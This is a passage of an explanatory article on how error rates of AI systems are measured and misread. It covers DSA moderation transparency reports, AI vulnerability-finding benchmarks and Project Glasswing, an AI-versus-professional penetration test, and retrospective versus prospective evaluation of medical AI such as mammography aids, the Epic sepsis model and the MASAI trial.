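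The same arithmetic can make AI look unfairly bad. If 30% of the posts that users report are violations, moderators with the same sensitivity and specificity as the software will have a precision of 89% on them. A critic could then contrast the moderators' 89% with the software's 2%, although both are equally good at identifying violations. Precision is still what matters to someone whose post was removed, but comparing precision provides evidence about skill only if violations were equally common in the posts each side reviewed.

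### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break down the accuracy figures by official language.

The law did not define these terms, and the first reports used very different denominators. Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, compared 19 large services. TikTok's error rate was the share of removed videos and adverts that it reinstated after an appeal. X gave the share of all suspensions, automated or not, that it overturned. Google checked samples, while Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat described their systems in words.

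A rate based on appeals depends on how many people appeal. If 300 of the 1,000 wrongful removals in the worked example end in a successful appeal, the error rate by TikTok's definition is 3%, even though 10% of removals were wrong. The platform could lower the reported rate further by making it harder to appeal or rejecting more appeals.

Successful appeals can still show the minimum number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives the example of a platform that promises 97% precision, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform has broken its promise, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. This conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error,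 such as goodwill. A low number of reversals, however, would not show that the platform had kept its promise. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA does not require platforms to set a precision target in advance, so there is usually no target to check the reversals against.

According to European Commission figures for the law's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The denominator includes only contested decisions, so 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. But the total number of mistakes is at least the nearly 50 million reversals, minus any that did not correct a mistake.

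A common template for transparency reports now asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them. The first reports to use it were due in late February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the template lets people compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare. The template asks for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because calculating recall also requires looking at content that stayed up.

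Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the new reports from eight large platforms and found problems in all of them. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the posts assessed |
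|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For every 100 violations, TikTok's recall implies 6.2 misses and its precision implies 2.3 harmless posts flagged, for a total of 8.5 mistakes. Its accuracy implies that 8.2% of all the posts assessed were misjudged. Both figures can be true only if about 96% of those posts were violations. For the worked example, the same steps give the correct share of violations, 1.5%.

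If each platform calculated its three figures on a single set of posts, Facebook and YouTube used something like a typical mix of content, while nearly everything TikTok assessed broke the rules. TikTok's recall of 94% and Facebook's of 52% therefore don't show that TikTok is less likely to miss a violation. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because that set would have to contain more violations than posts. The figures may be averages over different countries.

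Facebook's row also shows that a system can miss many violations and still have high accuracy when violations are rare. Its automated systems missed 48% of violations, but their accuracy rounds to 100%. Taken literally, YouTube's recall figures imply that its systems missed more than 99.8% of violations in user content but only 0.04% of those in adverts. Trujillo and colleagues say this raises questions about what the figures mean.

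An average can also hide poor performance in less common languages, which is why the law requires a breakdown by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Even perfect reports would not show whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because the accuracy requirement covers only automated moderation. Instagram reported 97% precision for its automated systems in the EU, and its precision for all enforcement worldwide was just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025. This difference does not establish that human moderators lowered the average, because the two figures cover different regions and periods, and people may have handled the harder posts. Davy recounts that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision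 and recall for both human and automated decisions. Meta published its first overall precision figures six years later, and they do not separate human decisions from automated ones.

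## Code security tools and the flaws nobody counted

A platform can estimate how many violations it missed by having people label a random sample of posts. This works poorly for software because people overlook many of the flaws in the code they check. In early 2026, an AI agent found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library that many programs use. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line more than five million times without flagging it. Everyone who examined FFmpeg in those sixteen years also missed the flaw, and no one's error rate included the miss.

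Reported flaws are much easier to count than missed ones. Suppose an AI tool reports 120 flaws in a program, 90 of them real, while human reviewers report 40, of which 36 are real. The AI's precision is 75% and the reviewers' is 90%. If the program contains 100 flaws, the AI's sensitivity is 90%. If it contains 1,000, the AI's sensitivity is only 9%, because it missed 910 flaws.

The count does show that the AI caught 2.5 times as many of the program's flaws as the reviewers did, whatever the total, because both searched the same program. The comparison would not hold if the AI had searched neglected software while the reviewers searched a heavily audited program. It also doesn't account for how serious each flaw is.

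### Estimating what everyone missed

Researchers can plant flaws in a program and see how many a tool finds. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study from the security company Snyk, did this with flaws that its researchers had confirmed an outsider could exploit. Such a test measures a tool's true sensitivity, but only for flaws like those planted. Shi and colleagues object that synthetic flaws are rarely as deep as real ones, which can depend on several distant parts of a program. AI models planted the flaws in Snyk's study, and a similar model may find them unusually easy or hard to spot. Snyk's researchers also warn that a reported flaw missing from the list of planted ones is not necessarily a false alarm, because the program may contain flaws that nobody planted.

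Another method is to run a tool on an old version of a program and check whether it finds the flaws that people have disclosed since. These flaws are real, but the list leaves out any still undiscovered, so it favours tools that search the way earlier researchers did. CyberGym, a well-known benchmark of this kind, gives credit for only one particular flaw in each task, so an agent that finds a different, genuine flaw scores nothing. A language model may also have read about the disclosed flaw during training.

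The overlap between two independent searchers gives a third estimate. If one finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same, the second has found half of the first one's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 flaws are half of the total:

*estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100*

Together, the two have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain. But searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If a program has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and two searchers each find 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 60 and on average they share 34. The formula then gives a total of about 106, leaving 20 undiscovered, but 164 actually remain. The underestimate is likely to be severe for two AI tools built on the same language model. When searchers specialise in different kinds of flaw, their small overlap makes the estimate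 too high.

### Datasets that flattered detectors

For years, researchers tested AI vulnerability detectors on large collections of functions, the short units that make up programs, each labelled as vulnerable or safe. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that these collections made the detectors look far better than they were.

Many labels were wrong. Dataset makers usually found a code change that fixed a security flaw and labelled every function it touched as vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up harmless code in the same change. In BigVul, a popular dataset, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. In another dataset, whose makers had used human annotators, the figure was 24%.

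The datasets also leaked test information into training. Up to 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in a test set were exact copies of functions in the training set. Because the data was split at random, a detector could be trained on later code and tested on earlier code, or trained on one part of a fix and tested on another part of the same fix.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with stricter labels, no exact copies and a test set made up of the most recent code. About 3% of its functions are vulnerable, a more realistic balance than in earlier collections. They scored detectors partly by F1, which combines precision and recall:

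*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with 80% recall and 47% precision has an F1 of 59%. StarCoder2, a mid-sized model trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's.

That fall, the result people usually quote, overstates the correction because the model had learned from BigVul's bad labels. After training on PrimeVul, the model scored 18.05%. Part of the remaining drop comes from flaws being rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

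Another measure in the paper avoids that problem. It sets a detector's threshold so that at most 0.5% of safe functions are flagged, then counts the flaws the detector misses. Under this rule, StarCoder2 caught 31% of the flaws when trained and tested on BigVul, and 10% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. The detectors really were weaker than they had seemed, but the experiment changed the labels, duplicates, dates and balance together, so it cannot show how much each mattered.

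None of this was visible in plain accuracy scores. StarCoder2 was 97% accurate on PrimeVul, but a program that called every function safe would have been slightly more accurate. GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, did no better than random guessing at telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

These results are now dated, but researchers still use the PrimeVul pairs. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) used 435 of them to test eight newer models, along with a second dataset that contains only vulnerable code. The second dataset can measure recall but not false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. Bad labels also persist. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's datasets, cites research that found label errors were endemic and lowered detectors' F1 by up to 20.7%. Bad labels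 can therefore make a detector look worse as well as better.

### Recent models on realistic code

Models have improved a lot since PrimeVul. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. The scores are useful evidence of how well models confirm a known flaw, but a company searching its own code has no such description to give them.

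Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Discovery or Memorization?*, using 132 real flaws in which software does something that looks legitimate but breaks its own rules about who may do what. They removed product names and other clues to the software's identity. They tested each agent once with access to the source code and once without, allowing 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best of the six systems in the main test, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of attempts. Together, the six found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. With more time and money, only 8 of 160 attempts on difficult cases succeeded. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got no score because all 20 of its attempts were blocked, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

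On 20 of the flaws, Yang and colleagues found that the agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts with the names hidden and 40.83% with them restored, so a benchmark that leaves the names in may give nearly twice the score. Some of that difference could come from familiarity with a product, which would also help in a search for new flaws. But remembering a published flaw would not give an agent the same advantage in finding an unpublished one.

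*VulnGym*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), gave agents the text of a security advisory and asked them to locate the flaw in a complete program. The best agent succeeded on 7 of the 31 hardest cases (22.58%). The same language model succeeded on only 3 with different software around it, so a low score may reflect the set-up as much as the model. Ji and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and they required agents to identify both the entry point and the dangerous operation to within five lines of code.

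Shi and colleagues built a benchmark that can be scored without a complete list of a program's flaws. It asks an agent to construct an input that makes a program take a particular path, which a computer can check with certainty. The best agent passed 55% of these tasks. In a separate open-ended exercise, five agents found 13 distinct confirmed bugs in six programs. The pass rate is trustworthy, but it measures only one part of finding flaws, and it is still unknown what share of the programs' bugs the agents found.

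AI tools that score poorly on benchmarks can still find many real flaws. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports high false-alarm rates for eight leading models, yet the researchers' own AI-based method found more than 100 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source projects. A tool that catches one flaw in five can find thousands if it searches enough software.

### AI agents and professional penetration testers

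None of those benchmark scores compares AI with people. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Ten penetration testers, specialists whom organisations hire to look for weaknesses before attackers do, took part for a flat fee of $2,000 each. The researchers also tested several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS.

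The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days, although such a test usually lasts one or two weeks. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers counted the first ten. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional P1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
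| Professional P2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Professional P4 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Average of all ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 61.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the better version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. But nine of the ten had a higher share of valid reports than it did. Two of the professionals' 71 reports were false, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS.

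The score adds points for each flaw's severity and technical difficulty. Severity points range from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Difficulty covers spotting a flaw and exploiting it, and participants scored less for only verifying a flaw than for exploiting it. This rewards skill more than a normal penetration test does, since clients usually care most about weaknesses that are easy to exploit. P4 found as many flaws as P1, including more severe ones, but came fourth because P4's flaws were technically simpler.

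The scoring did not penalise false reports. If it had deducted three points for each, P2 would have overtaken ARTEMIS for second place. An organisation might well want such a penalty, because its staff have to investigate every report. Even so, the better version of ARTEMIS would rank second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings, so its strong result does not depend on one unusual scoring formula.

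The cost comparison needs the same care as Microsoft's claim about cheaper diagnosis. The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant scored below the professionals' average, and the variant that came second cost $59 an hour.

The study also gives rare evidence of how many flaws skilled people miss. The ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws, but none of them found more than 13. Eight people found one flaw and six found another, which accounts for 14 of the 69 valid reports. If those were the two flaws that Lin and colleagues say most participants found, the other 55 reports cover the remaining 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws were found by only one person. With so many flaws found only once, an eleventh professional would probably find new ones.

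ARTEMIS missed a flaw that eight people found because it had trouble using a graphical interface. But it found a flaw on an older server that every professional missed because their browsers could not open the server's page. A ranking does not show that a university using both would have caught more flaws than with either alone.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for a firm statistical conclusion. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped. The result is still good evidence that an AI agent could compete with professionals in a short test on a real network. The models behind ARTEMIS date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

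### How much AI-written code is insecure

Claims about AI-written code often take the form of a single percentage, such as the share of AI-written functions that contain a flaw. If the figure is 12%, AI may be making software more dangerous or safer, depending on whether people would have introduced flaws in 8% or 20% of the same functions.

A fair comparison needs AI and human code written for similar tasks, in the same language, and with the same amount of testing and review. It also needs a sensible unit, because if AI writes functions twice as long as people do, its code may have more flaws per function but fewer per line. The method of finding flaws must suit both kinds of code, because a scanner that recognises familiar mistakes may miss unfamiliar ones.

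*LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of AI-written C and C++ functions from real projects, shows how difficult this is. It labels a function vulnerable if at least two of three automated scanners flagged it, so the labels miss flaws that the scanners missed. It identifies AI-written code from notes that programmers left in the project's history. If some programmers used AI without recording it, a human comparison group drawn from the same projects would include AI-written code, which would tend to hide any real difference between the two.

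Experiments avoid this by controlling who uses AI. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related programming tasks to people with and without an assistant built on an early OpenAI coding model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. This comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to give programmers an assistant. But the model is several generations out of date, so the finding cannot be applied to current tools.

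*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and three language models. The AI code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. The comparison with human code makes this much stronger evidence than a flaw rate for AI code alone. However, the study examined code as the models first produced it, and companies normally test and review code before use.

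### From findings to fixes in Project Glasswing

Anthropic keeps the largest public record of flaws found by AI. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report.

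By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had released patches for 629. Some of the real flaws were serious weaknesses in software that millions of people rely on.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the same record as a failure. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked fixed in the ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. The remaining entries were 193 flaws not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals.

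Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the disagreement. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The choice of numerator and denominator changes the apparent success rate twentyfold.

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed, of all candidates | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |
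| Patched, of all candidates | 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% |
| Marked fixed, of those reported in the ledger | 217 of 5,083 | 4.3% |
| Patched, of all reported flaws | 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what happens after a report, because maintainers can hardly fix a flaw they haven't been told about. It has improved since May, when Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as showing 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. VulnCheck complains that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but patches on the dashboard rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

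Most reported flaws still have no known patch, and faster discovery alone will not change that. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that patches are a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed findings but take a long time to appear. This is reasonable, and many of the reports are recent. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 96 of its 120 findings. That 80% rate is far better than Glasswing's, but the number of fixes is small.

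#### What the 94.2% includes

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic calls this figure its true positive rate, but it is precision, and it covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. These were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes more severe candidates. Precision across all candidates could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unreviewed ones are real, to 99%, if all of them are.

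The rate also defines success generously. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the rate counts duplicates as successes, along with flaws that maintainers will not fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the code. This answers VulnCheck's question about how the rate could rise while duplicates increased. Counting duplicates is fair in a measure of whether the AI was right, because a duplicate is a real flaw. But a duplicate adds nothing to the number of flaws fixed, and a maintainer has to spend time reading it.

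Maintainers can judge more harshly than reviewers. By early November, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. This shows that a maintainer should not expect 94 useful reports in every 100. It does not refute the 94.2%, because curl is one unusually well-audited project, and VulnCheck links these reports to a new service through which maintainers can receive unchecked findings.

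Expected harm depends as much on how severe the flaws are as on whether they are real. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of "critical and high" flaws could therefore fall by nearly half if it used the maintainers' ratings instead of Claude's.

A patch can also fail to fix the flaw fully. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom removed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. This result applies to AI-written patches for difficult flaws, so it does not show how many of Glasswing's 629 patches are incomplete.

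#### Whether Mythos finds more than its predecessors

Some criticisms of Glasswing also use a poor comparison. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's 442 finds make up only about 0.5% of the flaws published in 2026 in the main public catalogue, and that attackers have exploited just two of the 442. The first figure compares one company's programme with everyone else's work on all software, including work that used AI. The second could be good news, since the aim is to fix flaws before attackers use them.

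The ledger has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would have found the same flaws. In some cases, people or other tools evidently did find them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed first.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026 and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It found a clear jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about discovery. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations, some with access to Mythos, was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in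 credits for using the models, and a large increase in searching would have found more flaws even with an older model.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons to think that earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. AISLE says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weak evidence, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. The curl project is a better test, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. But even a very good new tool would find little in a program that other tools have already cleaned.

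Epoch AI concludes that Mythos may be comparable to an elite security researcher, and that its advantage over earlier models in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This would save maintainers a lot of time without necessarily increasing the number of flaws found.

Cost per flaw doesn't reliably show which model is better. If a company spends $1 million on an old model and finds 100 flaws, then spends $10 million on a new one and finds 400, the cost per flaw rises from $10,000 to $25,000. The new model may still be better, because the old one had already found the easiest flaws. To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, somebody would have to run both models on the same untouched code with the same amount of money.

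## Results on past records and results in live use

A retrospective study tests a system on records that existed before the study began, and the researchers usually know the answers. For example, they might run a security tool on old code to see whether it finds flaws that people have since disclosed. Most tests of diagnostic AI are also retrospective, because hospital archives are cheap and quick to use. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients as they arrive and wait to learn what was wrong with them, which can take years. AI systems often do worse in live use than on past records.

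### How past records flatter a system

When researchers test a system on past records, they usually drop those with a missing blood test or a blurred image, but a clinic still has to treat those patients. If a system catches 95% of disease on complete records but cannot process one patient in five, it catches only about 76% of disease by itself. Researchers may also exclude patients for reasons that nobody could have known at the time. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running AI models inside a hospital's record system, describes this fault as common. For example, leaving out everyone whose final diagnosis stayed uncertain makes the remaining cases easier, but a doctor cannot tell on the first day who those patients will be.

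Past records can also reveal the answer to a model, such as by showing that a doctor already suspected the disease. Computer scientists call this leakage. For example, a model that predicts infections may simply learn that patients with orders for antibiotics tend to have infections.

Archives also have the selective labels problem, because often only some patients had the test that would confirm a diagnosis. The invented system flagged 170 of 1,000 cases, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose doctors biopsy all 170 patients it flags but only a tenth of the other 830. The biopsy records then contain the 80 affected patients it caught but only 2 of the 20 it missed. A researcher who relies on these records will calculate a sensitivity of 98%, and a specificity of only 47% because most of the healthy patients it did not flag never had a biopsy. This is called verification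 bias, and it can make a system look better on one measure and worse on another.

Developers usually choose the operating point using data similar to their test data, often a random portion of the same archive. A new hospital may have different scanners and older patients. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, also lists changes in disease prevalence, coding systems and workflows among the reasons performance declines over time. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of healthy people, and a new scanner then raises everyone's score slightly. The system may now flag 15% of healthy people even though it ranks patients exactly as well as before. Resetting the threshold would solve this problem, but somebody would have to notice it first.

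Finally, nobody acts on the software's output in a retrospective study. In a clinic, staff may ignore a correct warning, accept a wrong one, or look less carefully because the software found nothing. Even a study of representative records cannot measure how often this happens.

### Computer-aided mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots on the images. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram unaided, then check the marks before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests.

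In a retrospective study, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer, and identified 115 cancers that radiologists had missed but could reasonably have acted on. The software marked 89 of them, or 77%. That result counts every marked cancer as caught, but a mark helps only if the radiologist takes it seriously. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each woman's mammogram, and one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss. The radiologist must then dismiss about 2,000 false marks for each such cancer, without also dismissing a correct mark.

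Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied results in practice, using about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection software during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The seven facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting the software and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

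*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) largely answered the objection that this was an early version of the software, used on film by radiologists who were still learning. The study examined about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They may have been reassured when the software marked nothing. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between the women could explain part of the results, but those differences are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

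By 2008 radiologists were using the software for about three-quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare, and it was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. In 2017, new billing codes ended its separate fee and included it in the general payment for a mammogram.

The same kind of software, which added little to the work of an American radiologist reading alone, did better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. Gilbert and colleagues (2008) had about 28,000 women's mammograms read both by two people and by one person with the software. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers. One reader with the software found 198 but recalled slightly more women for further tests. The software could apparently replace the second reader.

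### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

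*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It would have caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%.

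Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so hospital staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped.

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so changing it cannot explain the fall to 0.63.

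Leakage probably explains some of it, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested the model at Michigan, using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.62. When they also left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection, the AUC fell to about 0.5. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition of sepsis and making the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

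Wong and colleagues' study was also retrospective. Unlike Epic's figures, it came from independent researchers, who used their own definition of sepsis and tested the system at a hospital whose data had not been used to develop it. A retrospective study can therefore expose a weak system, though a good result from one is not enough to show that a system performs well.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

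Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a system that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 97% of cases serious enough for referral, while the programme's human graders caught 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. All of the images were clear enough to grade.

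Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought a person could read. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

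Rejecting a poor photograph is a sensible precaution, but the results have to include the rejected photographs. If the system performed as well in the clinics as it had on the archive, and rejected healthy and diseased eyes equally often, it would have identified about 77% of serious cases by itself. Referring everyone with a rejected image would bring sensitivity back to nearly 98%, but specificity would fall from 96% to 76%. In this setting, an unnecessary referral could mean a day off work and a long journey to a hospital.

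The trouble in the clinics was mainly with the photographs and the workflow, and people could fix much of it. Google's researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist would review a rejected image and the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. In a larger prospective study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) then used the system to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The system's lead was smaller than on the archive, but here it was compared with specialists and was looking for more advanced disease. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists prospective evidence for the system, now called ARDA, but no study comparing it directly with rival AI systems.

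### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can improve live medical work comes from breast screening, where earlier computer-aided detection had disappointed. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system.

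The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the date the next screening is due. The number of false alarms below is the number of women recalled minus the number of cancers found.

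| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with nearly the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The women were randomly assigned to their groups, so differences in age or health are unlikely to explain these results. The AI read images from live screening rather than a curated archive, and the radiologists could respond to its output as they would in normal practice. A result like this deserves far more weight than any of the retrospective comparisons with radiologists.

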